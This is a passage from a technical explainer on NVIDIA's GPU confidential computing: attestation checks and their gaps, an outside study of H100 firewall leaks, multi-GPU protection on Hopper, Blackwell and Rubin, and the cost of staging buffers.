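The phrase "driver measurements" in NVIDIA's documentation can be misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports that attestation passed even after they modified the guest driver and loaded it.

According to the thread, the GPU measures its fuses, its VBIOS and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. So a modified driver that delivers genuine firmware leaves the GPU in the expected state.

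The driver takes part in the key exchange, so a malicious driver could pass the session keys to the host, which could then decrypt everything in the staging buffers without having to bypass a firewall. To rule this out, the customer needs the CPU's attestation of the confidential VM in addition to the GPU's attestation. The CPU's attestation should cover the driver, either as part of the VM's disk image or through a further integrity check inside the VM.

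### A GPU with the mode off

The host's simplest trick is to offer an ordinary H100 with confidential mode off. The GPU is genuine and has a valid identity, but it can't complete the checks for confidential mode. The guest driver also reports the mode as off when the customer asks.

A customer who skips the checks might not notice if the firewalls are off. NVIDIA worked to make programs run in confidential mode without changes, so a working program is no evidence that the firewalls are active.

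The host might instead pass the check with a protected GPU and swap in an unprotected one afterwards. The replacement wouldn't have the session keys, so it couldn't read what the guest driver sends. This protection holds only if the report and the session belong to the same GPU. The later TEE.fail attack exploited that link with borrowed reports.

### A GPU in developer mode

CC-DevTools, the mode that leaves the performance counters on, is easier to pass off as full confidential mode because the driver behaves in much the same way in both. A known issue listed in NVIDIA's 2025 release notes makes this even easier, because the GPU is already marked as ready in CC-DevTools.

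A script that waits for the ready mark before loading the model would therefore load it immediately. A customer who runs the full attestation would notice the problem, because according to the same notes, attestation fails for a GPU in developer mode.

### A GPU with old firmware

Old firmware is harder to detect because it is genuine. Suppose NVIDIA fixes a VBIOS flaw in a new version, but a hostile host reinstalls the old one. The old version can pass the signature check because NVIDIA signed it. The verifier reads the version from the report, downloads the reference file for that version and finds that every measurement matches.

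NVIDIA can close this gap by revoking the certificate behind the old reference file. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users that they can no longer use a revoked driver or VBIOS and must switch to another version. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, and the verifier then includes a warning in its results. The customer needs a rule for handling such warnings, and would be wise to set a minimum firmware version too, since NVIDIA may take some time to revoke a certificate after a flaw is discovered.

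The GPU itself may offer another defence by refusing older firmware. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that downgrading the firmware of HGX Hopper, NVIDIA's eight-GPU boards, from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is not supported. This could mean that the hardware refuses the old firmware or only that NVIDIA advises against installing it. A refusal is plausible because NVIDIA has built firmware revocation into its GPUs since before Hopper.

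### When a genuine GPU fails

A failed attestation doesn't always mean an attack. Some H100s can repair themselves by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel. This sets more fuses, which changes the measurements because the attestation report covers the fuses. NVIDIA warns that drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognise the repair, so they report a mismatch.

NVIDIA's general advice to a customer who sees a mismatch is to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again, and to stop using the device if the problem remains. This is sensible, but after several false alarms an operator may start to mark GPUs as ready by hand.

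### Known flaws in the firmware

NVIDIA has fixed security flaws in the firmware of its Hopper systems. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a VBIOS misconfiguration that could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debugging access. It affects firmware up to and including 1.7.1, the last version before the rollback limit. NVIDIA's matrix doesn't explain the limit, but preventing a return to firmware with this flaw would be a good reason for it. NVD's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* describes a similar problem in the LS10 component.

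The stated consequence of both flaws is denial of service, which a hostile host can cause without them. That is less serious than debugging access might suggest on a chip that has to hide its memory.

Two earlier flaws affected the same eight-GPU boards, and firmware version 1.6.0 fixed both. One let a customer with access to a GPU write to an unsupported register and put the GPU into a bad state, and the listed result was again denial of service. The other was more serious. According to an advisory from the UAE's Cyber Security Council, published by ADGM, someone who already controlled the server's management controller could take over a second controller on the GPU board, with possible consequences including reading and altering data.

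If the GPU blocks these controllers from customer data, as NVIDIA intends, the more serious flaw shouldn't expose a model's weights. None of the four descriptions mentions access to the protected region. But they show that configuration and firmware mistakes happen in the layer that sets up the firewalls, so customers have reason to insist on recent versions.

### How much depends on NVIDIA?

"Hardware enforcement" may not be the right name for all of this. Circuits on the GPU block the host's reads, but firmware sets up those circuits, wipes the memory and signs the report. NVIDIA writes the firmware, keeps most of it closed and holds the key that signs it.

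Attestation doesn't remove this dependence. A matching measurement proves that the GPU is running the firmware NVIDIA expects, but not that the firmware is free of mistakes. Outsiders can't easily check for mistakes themselves. The IETF describes a public service where anyone can download the reference files, but a hash of closed firmware doesn't show how the firmware works.

If NVIDIA turned malicious, a government compelled it, or a thief obtained its keys, someone could sign firmware that leaves the firewalls off. The measurements would change, but whoever controlled all the signing keys could also sign a matching reference file, and the customer's verifier would accept the GPU.

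NVIDIA also provides the identities. It places the secret keys in the GPUs and runs the root certificate authority. It says it doesn't support certificates from anyone else for the external security chips.

The checks also rely on NVIDIA's online services, even when the verifier belongs to another company. Intel's local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs, for example, gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores this information on the customer's premises for offline use. Customers must apply for it and have an agreement with NVIDIA. Stored information can go out of date, so an offline verifier might accept a GPU or firmware version that NVIDIA has since revoked.

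A hostile host controls the network, so it can block the verifier's requests to the online services, but then the verification fails and the customer sends no data. The host also can't replay an old confirmation that a certificate is still good, provided the verifier checks the random number in the response.

The objection is therefore correct about NVIDIA but mostly wrong about the host. The host can't sign firmware, so it can't write its own rules for the firewalls even though it controls the server. "Hardware enforcement" is a reasonable description of what the host faces, but the customer has no such protection against NVIDIA.

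Anyone who uses a chip has to trust its maker to some extent, and confidential VMs depend on AMD or Intel in much the same way. Firmware extends that trust past the sale, because a maker that can no longer alter the silicon could still betray its customers in any later update. A cautious customer can reduce this risk by keeping a list of measurements from versions already in use and refusing new ones until outside researchers have had time to examine them, though this delays security fixes.

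## Testing the H100 from the host: the IBM and Ohio State study

Most public information about the H100's firewalls comes from NVIDIA, which designed them. The fullest outside examination is *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, which eight researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University posted in July 2025 (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). Gu and colleagues presented the final version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, at the MLSys conference in 2026.

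The researchers found no way through the firewalls. They did find that the host can see some of the information the guest driver and the GPU use to coordinate their work, such as the length of a command, and can alter a few of the signals that report when a job has finished. Neither gives the host a model's weights, but the length of a command can reveal something about what the customer is doing, and a false signal might make the driver act too early.

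### The test server

The server had two AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP enabled and eight H100s with 80 GB of memory each. NVIDIA's software could assign only one GPU to a confidential VM at the time, so the study doesn't cover traffic between GPUs. The researchers used two confidential VMs with 64 GB of main memory each. One ran NVIDIA driver 550.54.15 with CUDA 12.4, and the other ran driver 570.86.15 with CUDA 12.8. They didn't test Intel's TDX.

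Two parts of the guest driver run in the kernel of the customer's operating system: the core driver and a driver for unified memory, which lets programs use main memory and GPU memory as if they were one. NVIDIA publishes the source code of both, and the researchers added code to each to record commands, replies, keys and times.

They couldn't do the same with the software that CUDA programs use directly, because NVIDIA keeps its source code closed. But that software calls OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library, so they loaded their own version and recorded the calls. The firmware of the FSP, GSP and SEC2 is also closed, so the researchers had to infer how these processors work from the messages going in and out and from NVIDIA's patents.

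The researchers used these recordings to learn what each piece of data meant. The recordings aren't attacks, because a hostile host couldn't add recording code to the guest driver. For the GSP's command queues, the researchers then looked at the same memory from the hypervisor to see how much of it a host could read.

### Scanning the control registers

The BAR0 decoupler, which hides control registers from the host, was the easiest part of the firewall to test from outside. BAR0 covers 16 MB of addresses on the H100. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that reads the whole range at 4-byte intervals, which takes 4,194,304 reads. They ran it on two H100s, one with confidential mode off and the other with it on.

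| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% (about 333,000) | 0.02% (1,042) |
| Zero | 11.81% (about 495,000) | 99.78% (about 4,185,000) |
| An error code | 80.25% (about 3,366,000) | 0.19% (about 8,000) |

The number of addresses that returned nonzero values fell from about 333,000 with the mode off to 1,042 with it on, a drop of more than 99%. This comparison is more informative than the one in Gu and colleagues' conference slides, which summarise the result as the decoupler hiding 99.78% of the control registers. That isn't quite what the scan measured, because most of the addresses returned an error or a zero even with the mode off, and many of them may not contain a register at all.

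The change in the error codes may also help the customer, because an attacker can use the errors returned with the mode off to guess which addresses are worth trying. With the mode on, nearly every address returns zero, so the attacker can't tell a hidden register from an empty address. The researchers can't either, and they also can't tell a hidden register from a visible one that happened to contain zero.

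One larger limit of the scan is that it tested only whether the host can read the registers, not whether it can write to them. A register that returns zero when read could still accept a new value, and an attacker would gain more from changing the GPU's settings than from reading them. The scan is therefore good evidence that the decoupler restricts reads by the host, but weaker evidence that it restricts writes.

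The other limit is that the meaning of the 1,042 fields isn't public. The percentage is a poor measure of the danger, since a single sensitive register could be enough to defeat the firewall. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what each field does and why the host needs it.

The IBM and Ohio State researchers published no similar scan of BAR1 or BAR2, the windows onto GPU memory. There is indirect evidence that the firewall blocks BAR2. The guest driver stops using it for protected memory and takes a slower, encrypted route instead, which NVIDIA would have had little reason to build if the direct one still worked. Trying to read known data through each window would have been a stronger test of whether the firewall keeps the host out of protected GPU memory, the rule that matters most to customers.

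### Commands to the GSP

Because the BARs are blocked, the guest driver and the GPU have to exchange data through staging buffers that the host can read. Gu and colleagues followed six kinds of traffic through these buffers, starting with the commands that the driver sends to the GSP to manage the GPU.

The commands and the replies have separate queues in main memory, each with 63 slots of 4,096 bytes. The GSP locates the queues using a table with 129 entries: one for the table itself, one for each queue's header, and one for each of the 126 slots. The headers record how far the driver and the GSP have got through the queues.

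To send a command, the driver encrypts the command's contents in private memory, adds a header and copies both into a slot. The GSP verifies and decrypts the contents, carries out the command and encrypts its reply with a different key. The researchers intercepted these exchanges in the driver and labelled them using a list of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit.

The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the table and all the headers in plaintext. From the hypervisor, the researchers could read a command's sequence number and the number of slots it occupied. They write that the host can infer a command's type with high accuracy if the command fills more than one slot. This is presumably because few types of command are that long.

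A host would first have to find the queues among many gigabytes of memory. The table's recognisable layout makes this easier, so the host doesn't need help from inside the confidential VM.

A command's type is far less useful to an attacker than its contents. From the headers, the host might learn that a program has started or that the driver is setting up memory, but it wouldn't see the prompt or the weights. The host already knows roughly when the customer is busy, and the headers add detail that could help an attacker time another attack.

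Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and the other queue data as well as the commands. This may not hide the length of a command, because the host can still watch which slots change. The driver could hide the length by padding every command to the same number of slots, but this would require more copying. Some of the header also has to stay readable, since the GSP needs the authentication tag to check the rest.

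### The timing of small transfers

To read or write a small piece of protected GPU memory, the driver sends the GSP a command with the size, source and destination, and the GSP moves the data through an encrypted staging buffer.

Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 of these transfers over the life of one confidential VM, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. They ranged from 8 to 4,096 bytes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because sending the command took up most of it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

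An attacker who could time the transfers might therefore be able to tell large ones from small ones, even though the command that contains the size is encrypted. The researchers measured the times with code inside the guest driver, but a hostile host would have to estimate them from changes in the queues, which would probably be less precise. The researchers also didn't use the times to recover any of the customer's data.

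The timing leak may give the host little information that it couldn't get more easily. AES-GCM ciphertext is the same length as the data, so the host could work out the data's size by watching how much of the staging buffer changed. Timing would matter more if a future driver hid that size.

Gu and colleagues suggest that the driver and the GSP could either make every transfer take the same time or add random delays. Random delays would protect less, because an attacker who observes enough similar transfers can average them out. Fixed times would slow small transfers, but this path carried only a few thousand of them in the life of a virtual machine, and the copy engines, not the GSP, move most of a model's data.

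### Reports of memory faults

A memory fault occurs when a program uses an address that is invalid or currently unavailable. In confidential mode, the driver receives encrypted fault reports from the GSP.

The researchers wrote a program that deliberately causes faults and traced the fault reports through both drivers. The GSP places the reports in two buffers in open memory, one for faults where the GPU can retry the access and one for faults where it can't. Each report carries an authentication tag so the driver can detect whether the host has changed it.

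The GSP leaks information when it signals a new report. It updates a pointer that shows how far it has filled the buffer, and NVIDIA places this pointer in BAR0, in registers that normally count memory accesses. The host can read those registers too, so it can count the faults, but it can't read the encrypted reports to find out which addresses caused them.

Gu and colleagues rate the risk as low because faults are rare, and they propose no fix. That rating seems right for a program that faults only when it has a bug. Programs that rely on unified memory may be an exception, because the driver can use faults to determine which data to move to the GPU. The number of faults could then show when such a program starts using new data.

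### Starting work on unified memory

Unified memory needs the most elaborate protection of the six because automatically moving data back and forth requires a steady stream of commands to the copy engines.

Each copy engine takes its commands from a queue, and a pointer marks where the new entries end. When the engine finishes a job, it changes a value in memory to signal completion to the driver.

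In confidential mode the driver can't write to these queues, so it sends its first commands through SEC2. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the next steps and found that the driver uses SEC2 only to build a second system, which then delivers the regular commands.

This second system has 16 launch channels, so 16 jobs can be under way at once. Each launch channel is paired with a confirmation channel that resets it after each job. When the driver sends signed commands, SEC2 writes the queues and pointers for all 32 channels into the protected region. It also stores a fixed schedule for each launch channel. The channel alternates between a decryption step that is always the same and a run step that changes with every job.

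Suppose the driver then wants to write new page table entries so that a program can use some more GPU memory.

1. The driver chooses a free launch channel and encrypts the commands for the page table with that channel's key. It prepares a run step for this job and encrypts that too. It places both in open memory.
2. The launch channel's decryption step decrypts the run step into the protected region.
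3. The run step decrypts the page table commands, puts them in another copy engine's queue inside the protected region, and starts that engine.
4. The run step triggers the confirmation channel. This channel moves the launch channel's pointer forward by two places, so that the next job begins with the decryption step again. The driver can't move this pointer itself, because it is in the protected region.
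5. The copy engines encrypt their completion signals and place them in open memory. The driver decrypts them and learns that the job is done.

The host can delay or destroy these messages, but it can't read the page table commands or change them without detection. The completion signals have the same protection.

The exposed part is the SEC2 channel that starts the process. Its queue, pointer and completion signals are in unprotected memory, and the driver neither signs nor encrypts them. A host could change the queue so that SEC2 fetches different commands, but SEC2 would check the signature on those commands and refuse to run any that the host had written. Gu and colleagues therefore classify the attack as denial of service.

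Their conclusion holds for forged commands, but old commands are a harder case. A valid signature proves who wrote a command but not, by itself, that the command is due now, so a host that controls the queue might try to make SEC2 run a genuine command twice or skip one. A good design would include a counter in the signed data, as the copy engines do with their initialization vectors. Gu and colleagues demonstrated no such attack, so whether SEC2's closed firmware is vulnerable remains an open question.

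### Orders to wipe memory

On an ordinary GPU, a copy engine wipes the memory that a program releases. In confidential mode, the driver sends SEC2 a signed command to wipe that memory. Gu and colleagues intercepted the driver's signing function and traced the calls back to the GPU's memory manager, which selects the memory to wipe.

The driver signs these commands but doesn't encrypt them, so the host can read them and may be able to learn how much memory a program has released and at which addresses. The host can't read what was stored there.

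SEC2 can't encrypt, so the completion signals that report a finished wipe are unprotected, and the host could change them.

If the host faked such a signal, the driver might proceed as if SEC2 had wiped the memory when it hadn't, and allocate it to another program with the old data still in it. This would break the isolation between two programs in the same confidential VM, but the memory would remain in the protected region, so the host still couldn't read it. To exploit this, the attacker would also need to control a program inside the VM. The researchers describe manipulation of the signals as a possible risk and report no working attack. The separate wipe when the GPU resets doesn't depend on these signals.

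Earlier NVIDIA drivers signed the wipe orders with the same key as the other commands that the driver's core sends to SEC2. The newest driver in the study had a separate signing key for the wipe orders, plus an encryption key that nothing yet used. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the orders with that key. This would hide them from the host, but it wouldn't protect the completion signals, which travel in the opposite direction. The researchers ask NVIDIA to explain why SEC2 can't encrypt.

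### What CUDA programs send

The last path matters most because it carries the customer's own work, but the researchers could see less of it than of the other paths. To study it, they wrote a small program that reserves GPU memory, copies data there and runs a calculation. The program used CUDA's low-level functions, which gave them more control over each step.

An earlier project, PipeLLM, had found that CUDA uses OpenSSL for its encryption. Gu and colleagues recorded the OpenSSL calls to see which keys CUDA was using, and matched these to the session keys from the driver's exchange with the GSP. CUDA gets one set of keys for SEC2 and another for the copy engines. It then does most of its work without calling the open parts of the driver again, so the recording code in those parts captures little of it.

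The researchers list five things that would need protection:

- the customer's data, including the weights
- the program that runs on the GPU
- the arguments the program receives, such as the addresses of its data
- a launch record, which tells the GPU where the program is and how many threads to start
- the queues that hold all these commands

The keys the researchers observed fit the expected design for the data and the program, in which CUDA encrypts both and a copy engine decrypts them into the protected region. The researchers could only reason about how a secure design would handle the arguments, the launch record and the queues. They suggest that CUDA encrypts the arguments and the launch record, and that it starts work through SEC2 or through launch channels like those for unified memory.

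The researchers found no leak on this path, but they could see too little of it for that to be strong evidence that none exists. They could read the driver's source code for all three paths with the clearest leaks or unprotected signals. If NVIDIA's programmers left some headers in plaintext in the open code, they may have made similar choices in the closed code.

Later work suggests that the closed-source part can be at least partly examined. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) reconstructs the commands that this software sends to the GPU when a program calls a CUDA function. Its aim was to understand the driver's behaviour, not to test confidential mode, but a similar reconstruction on a protected H100 could show whether the arguments and launch records are encrypted when they cross the bus.

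### NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a response. An early November 2026 copy of NVIDIA's page thanking outside researchers for reporting security problems lists many names from 2025 and 2026, but none of the study's eight researchers.

NVIDIA may have fixed some of the problems without an announcement, or decided that they didn't count as vulnerabilities. The second explanation is plausible because companies usually reserve security bulletins for flaws that break a promise, and NVIDIA promises to hide the customer's data, not every sign of activity. Gu and colleagues conclude in their slides that the system protects bulk data "but not always the context around it".

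The separate keys for wipe orders are the one clear improvement in the study, but NVIDIA introduced them before the paper came out, so they can't be a response to it.

Gu and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the staging buffers. Because everything has to pass through memory that the host can read, NVIDIA's developers must decide whether to encrypt each object, sign it or leave it unprotected, and they can easily overlook one. NVIDIA has kept the staging buffers. Its August 2025 release notes list them for single GPUs of both the Hopper generation and its successor, Blackwell, and the final version of the study reports the same for the later driver 590. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) also found that two Blackwell systems still use the encrypted link between the confidential VM and the GPU.

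NVIDIA could encrypt the queue headers or disguise the timing of transfers while keeping the staging buffers, so their continued use doesn't mean that every leak remains. The core driver is open, so outsiders can check each new version for header encryption. The completion signals from SEC2 may be harder to fix, because a driver update can't add encryption to a processor that lacks it, and NVIDIA hasn't said whether new firmware could.

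## Several GPUs together: Protected PCIe on Hopper and encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Many language models are too large for one GPU. A model with 200 billion weights of one byte each takes up 200 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB, so the customer has to divide the model among at least three GPUs. One common method splits the arithmetic of every layer among the GPUs, which then have to combine their partial results before any of them can start the next layer.

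The hospital's model, which computes 2 × 3 + 4 × 1, could be split across two GPUs. The first holds the weight 2 and computes 2 × 3 = 6, while the second holds the weight 4 and computes 4 × 1 = 4. One GPU must then send its result to the other, which adds the two to get the score, 10. GPUs running a large model exchange thousands of numbers at a time, typically twice per layer, for every word the model produces.

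On an ordinary server, a program on one GPU can write over NVLink directly into another GPU's memory. In confidential mode, the receiving H100's NVLink firewall blocks this write, even when both GPUs are assigned to the same customer.

### Passing data through the copy engines

The 6 has to go through the copy engines instead. The first GPU's copy engine encrypts it and writes it to the second GPU's open region. The second GPU's copy engine then decrypts it and writes it to the protected region, where the program on that GPU adds its own 4 and gets 10.

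The links and the NVSwitch chips that connect them carry only ciphertext, so the customer doesn't have to trust them. But NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its multi-GPU mode warns that going through a copy engine adds delay and constraints that can slow some programs.

A compute engine can normally send each result as soon as it is ready, but with encryption it has to pass the data to a copy engine, and the receiving GPU has to wait for a second copy engine to finish. The data are also written to memory and read back one extra time. In a model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer, each word requires 160 exchanges, so a delay of 20 microseconds per exchange would add 3.2 milliseconds to each word.

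Customers may never have been able to use this method in a finished product. According to a reply in the forum thread *Use CC in multi-GPU system (with NvSwitch)*, the early-access software let a customer assign several GPUs to one confidential VM, but the GPUs worked independently, without NVLink. That is enough only when each GPU can hold a complete copy of the model. By August 2025, NVIDIA allowed only one GPU per confidential VM in the H100's normal confidential mode.

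### Protected PCIe gives up encryption between GPUs

In April 2025, NVIDIA announced the general availability of Protected PCIe, a mode for Hopper servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. The hypervisor assigns all eight GPUs and the four NVSwitches between them to one confidential VM. Data crossing PCIe between the VM and the GPUs still pass through staging buffers encrypted, but NVIDIA treats the NVLink connections as trusted, so data cross them in plaintext at full speed.

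This puts the switches inside the trusted computing base, so the customer has to check them too. NVIDIA extended attestation to cover the switches' configuration and provides a separate verifier for the mode.

NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* explains that the mode reserves the switches for one confidential VM. Sharing them would be dangerous when they carry plaintext, because one wrong routing setting could deliver the hospital's data to another customer's GPU.

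Protected PCIe reserves all eight GPUs for one customer, even if that customer needs only three. It works only on NVIDIA's air-cooled eight-GPU boards, and only with NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. NVIDIA (2025) lists direct access between GPUs as working in Protected PCIe, while the same functions return an error in single-GPU mode. If software tries to copy data from one GPU to another through main memory instead, the copy fails.

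### What a malicious hypervisor can do in this mode

Protected PCIe leaves each GPU's firewalls on, so the hypervisor still can't read the weights through a BAR. It also has no GPU of its own on the NVLink network unless it holds back one of the eight. In that case, a customer who counts the attestation reports would find only seven GPUs and should refuse to load the model.

The hypervisor can still interrupt the work, watch the timing of transfers and record everything in the staging buffers. Recording is a slightly greater risk here than on a single H100 because Protected PCIe doesn't support key rotation, the replacement of session keys while the VM is running. NVIDIA warns in its August 2025 release notes that an attacker with full rights on the server could collect ciphertext and try to break it or the key. Getting new keys requires shutting down the confidential VM and starting it again.

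The danger from long use of one key seems small. At 10 gigabytes per second, it takes about five days to encrypt 2⁴⁸ blocks of 16 bytes. Even then, the standard bound for AES limits an attacker's advantage in telling the ciphertext from random bits to less than one in eight billion, and telling them apart is far short of decrypting the data. A more practical problem is that the counter that supplies the initialization vectors can run out, which makes transfers fail and crashes the customer's program.

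The switches are a new target for the hypervisor, which might try to change their routing or install different firmware. Attestation should expose such a change if the customer's verifier can measure it. But Gu and colleagues tested only one GPU per confidential VM, so their scan of the H100's control registers does not show which switch registers the host can still read or change.

### What someone with access to the links could do

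An attacker who can tap NVLink is in a much stronger position than one who controls only the hypervisor. A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that a physical attack could expose the data on these links.

Someone eavesdropping on the hospital's two GPUs would see the 6. If they also knew the weight 2, perhaps because the hospital uses a published model, they could divide 6 by 2 and recover the patient's measurement, 3. The calculation would be harder with a real model, but the intermediate results still depend on the prompt, and an attacker could use a published model to test guesses about it.

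An attacker who could alter the traffic might do more harm. Without AES-GCM, presumably no authentication tag would expose a deliberate change. If the attacker replaced the 6 with a 0, the second GPU would compute a score of 4, and the patient wouldn't see a specialist.

The forum reply lists three obstacles. NVLink is NVIDIA's own technology, so an analyser for it is probably harder to obtain than one for PCIe. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach it. The attachment could also disturb the signals enough to slow the GPUs or corrupt data, which the customer might notice.

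These obstacles should stop a technician with an hour alone in the data centre. They are weaker against a government or a large company, which could study the protocol and practise the modification on its own hardware. NVIDIA's general threat model covers interposers on PCIe, so on Hopper, data going to the GPUs has more physical protection than data passing between them. According to the forum reply, this is an explicit trade of security for performance, made to meet customer demand. The trade is reasonable for a customer whose main worry is a compromised hypervisor.

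### Blackwell encrypts the links themselves

NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, has encryption circuits in NVLink. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, these circuits encrypt and decrypt at or near the full speed of the link, so the data no longer have to pass through the copy engines. In the hospital example, the 6 leaves the first GPU as ciphertext, and the second GPU decrypts it on arrival.

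The switches forward data they can't decrypt, so they are no longer part of the trusted computing base. Someone who taps a link also gets ciphertext, though they can probably still see the amount and timing of the traffic. Blackwell doesn't need Protected PCIe, and the administrator selects the ordinary confidential mode whether the VM gets one GPU or eight.

Nertney and Mandakolathur described confidential VMs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580, from the same month, list only single-GPU support for Blackwell. In the forum thread, a user started a confidential VM with eight GPUs, found that NVLink didn't appear, and was told that support would come in a later release. Someone later reported in the thread that eight B200s were working with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption.

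That message is evidence that the mode works, but it isn't a security test. The user also looked for public documentation of the encryption and found none. Outsiders would want to know how the GPUs agree on their keys, and whether they reject replayed messages as the copy engines do.

### Which GPUs support which mode

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition for its confidential containers reference design, which runs packaged programs inside confidential VMs. The design's *Release Notes* add servers with the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, in version 1.1.0. The following summary for late 2026 draws on these documents, the driver notes and the forum report.

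| GPU | One GPU per confidential VM | Several GPUs in one confidential VM | Data between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Supported | Supported in Protected PCIe, with driver 570 or later | Plaintext over NVLink |
| B200 | Supported, with driver 580 or later | Supported; a user reports success with driver 590 | Encrypted over NVLink |
| B300 | Supported | Supported | Encrypted over NVLink |
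| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Supported, with driver 580 or later | Not supported | No NVLink |

All the GPUs in a server must be in the same mode. In single-GPU mode, one server can host several confidential VMs, each with its own GPU. NVIDIA introduced this feature for Hopper with driver 580. The release notes require a single VM only in multi-GPU mode, although *Supported Platforms*, which covers the same software, appears to require one in single-GPU mode too.

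In NVIDIA's container design, a multi-GPU VM gets every GPU in the server, even on Blackwell, although the phrase "up to eight GPUs" in Nertney and Mandakolathur's description could include smaller groups. Encrypted links could make it safer to divide one server's GPUs among several customers, because misrouted data would still be encrypted.

### Does Blackwell encrypt the contents of GPU memory?

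Encrypting a link protects data only while it is moving between devices. The H100 stores data in its memory chips as plaintext. NVIDIA's documents support the claim of encrypted memory for only one Blackwell product, although some descriptions extend it to the whole generation.

That product is the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. NVIDIA states in its August 2025 release notes that transactions between this GPU and its "external video memory DRAM" are encrypted. The B200 entry in the same document is otherwise almost identical but does not include this statement.

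The difference is probably because the RTX PRO 6000's memory is "external". Its memory chips sit on the circuit board around the GPU, where an attacker could probe the connections, much as they could with a server's main memory. The B200's memory, like the H100's, is inside the same package as the processor, so NVIDIA has less reason to encrypt it.

Nertney and Mandakolathur may have contributed to the confusion by writing that the hypervisor can't access the keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". They are describing both Hopper and Blackwell, and Hopper's memory holds plaintext, so their sentence doesn't show that the B200 encrypts its memory. Customers should assume that the B200 and B300 don't encrypt their memory unless NVIDIA states otherwise.

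Memory encryption makes little difference to the hypervisor's attack, because when the hypervisor reads through a BAR, the GPU's own memory controller would decrypt the data before returning them, just as it does for the customer's program. Only the firewall stops that read. Encryption protects against someone who attaches probes to the memory or removes the chips. NVIDIA's one sentence about the RTX PRO 6000 doesn't specify whether the card would also detect ciphertext that such a person had changed or replaced with an older copy.

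### Rubin extends the design to a rack

The Vera Rubin NVL72, from the generation after Blackwell, connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in one rack. In January 2026, NVIDIA described a single trusted environment that covers all of them and encrypts the links between GPUs, between CPUs, from CPU to GPU, and to other devices. NVIDIA's list of protected paths doesn't include the connection between a GPU and its own memory.

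The new CPU matters as much as the new GPU, because without a confidential VM on the CPU side, the hypervisor could read the session keys from main memory, as it could have done in the Azure preview of the A100. NVIDIA's Blackwell racks use the older Grace CPU, and NVIDIA's comparison of Grace and Vera lists confidential computing as supported on Vera and not available on Grace. In *Secure AI*, Supermicro nonetheless markets a Grace-based rack, the GB300 NVL72, with NVIDIA Confidential Computing. NVIDIA's entry is better evidence because it describes NVIDIA's own processor, so a buyer should ask Supermicro what hides the VM's memory from the host.

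NVLink encryption is also more useful in a rack than on a single board. The rack's switches sit in separate trays that technicians can replace while the system is running. If the switches handled plaintext, the customer would have to trust every replacement.

But the switches can also add up partial results from many GPUs as they forward data, which according to NVIDIA can halve the traffic for some operations. If the data is encrypted with an ordinary cipher, a switch has to decrypt it before it can usefully add the numbers. Customers will therefore probably either lose this feature in confidential mode or have to trust the switches with keys.

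Rubin's firewall also has a harder job than the H100's. The H100 can block all direct CPU reads of protected memory because the confidential VM uses staging buffers instead. On Vera Rubin, programs can treat CPU and GPU memory as one pool, so a program on the CPU may need to read GPU memory directly. If confidential mode supports such reads, the hardware has to allow them from the customer's confidential VM and block them from the hypervisor running on the same CPU.

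By late 2026, NVIDIA described the rack as in full production. NVIDIA's notes for the confidential-container design, up to version 1.1.0, don't list Rubin among the supported platforms. NVIDIA has designed protection for a whole rack, but customers who want a documented multi-GPU setup still have to use an eight-GPU Hopper or Blackwell server.

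## Direct access between GPU and confidential VM: TDISP and the cost of staging buffers

Blackwell's encrypted links let GPUs exchange data at close to full speed, but data moving between a GPU and the confidential VM still goes through staging buffers. The PCIe standard now includes an alternative, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), where TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a general name for protected areas such as confidential VMs. TDISP lets a device that has passed a check read and write the VM's private memory directly.

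### Why the data need a detour

The H100's firewalls block direct CPU access to the GPU's protected region, even by the guest driver. The server's CPU similarly restricts devices' access to a confidential VM's memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes how the IOMMU checks each DMA request against a table that records who owns each page of main memory. A device can reach the hypervisor's pages and any pages a confidential VM has chosen to share, but the IOMMU blocks requests for private pages. Without this check, the hypervisor could order a device to copy the VM's private memory.

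The VM and the GPU can therefore share only memory that the host can also read, so the sender has to encrypt everything it puts there and the receiver has to decrypt it.

The GPU's copy engine has circuits for this work, but the guest does it in software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that on a server with eight B200s and Intel TDX, only about one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. One core could encrypt at most 13.9 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and actual transfers reached about 10 GB/s. Four threads were no faster than one, and with sixteen, transfers to the GPU slowed to 5.4 GB/s.

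### Loading 64 GB of weights

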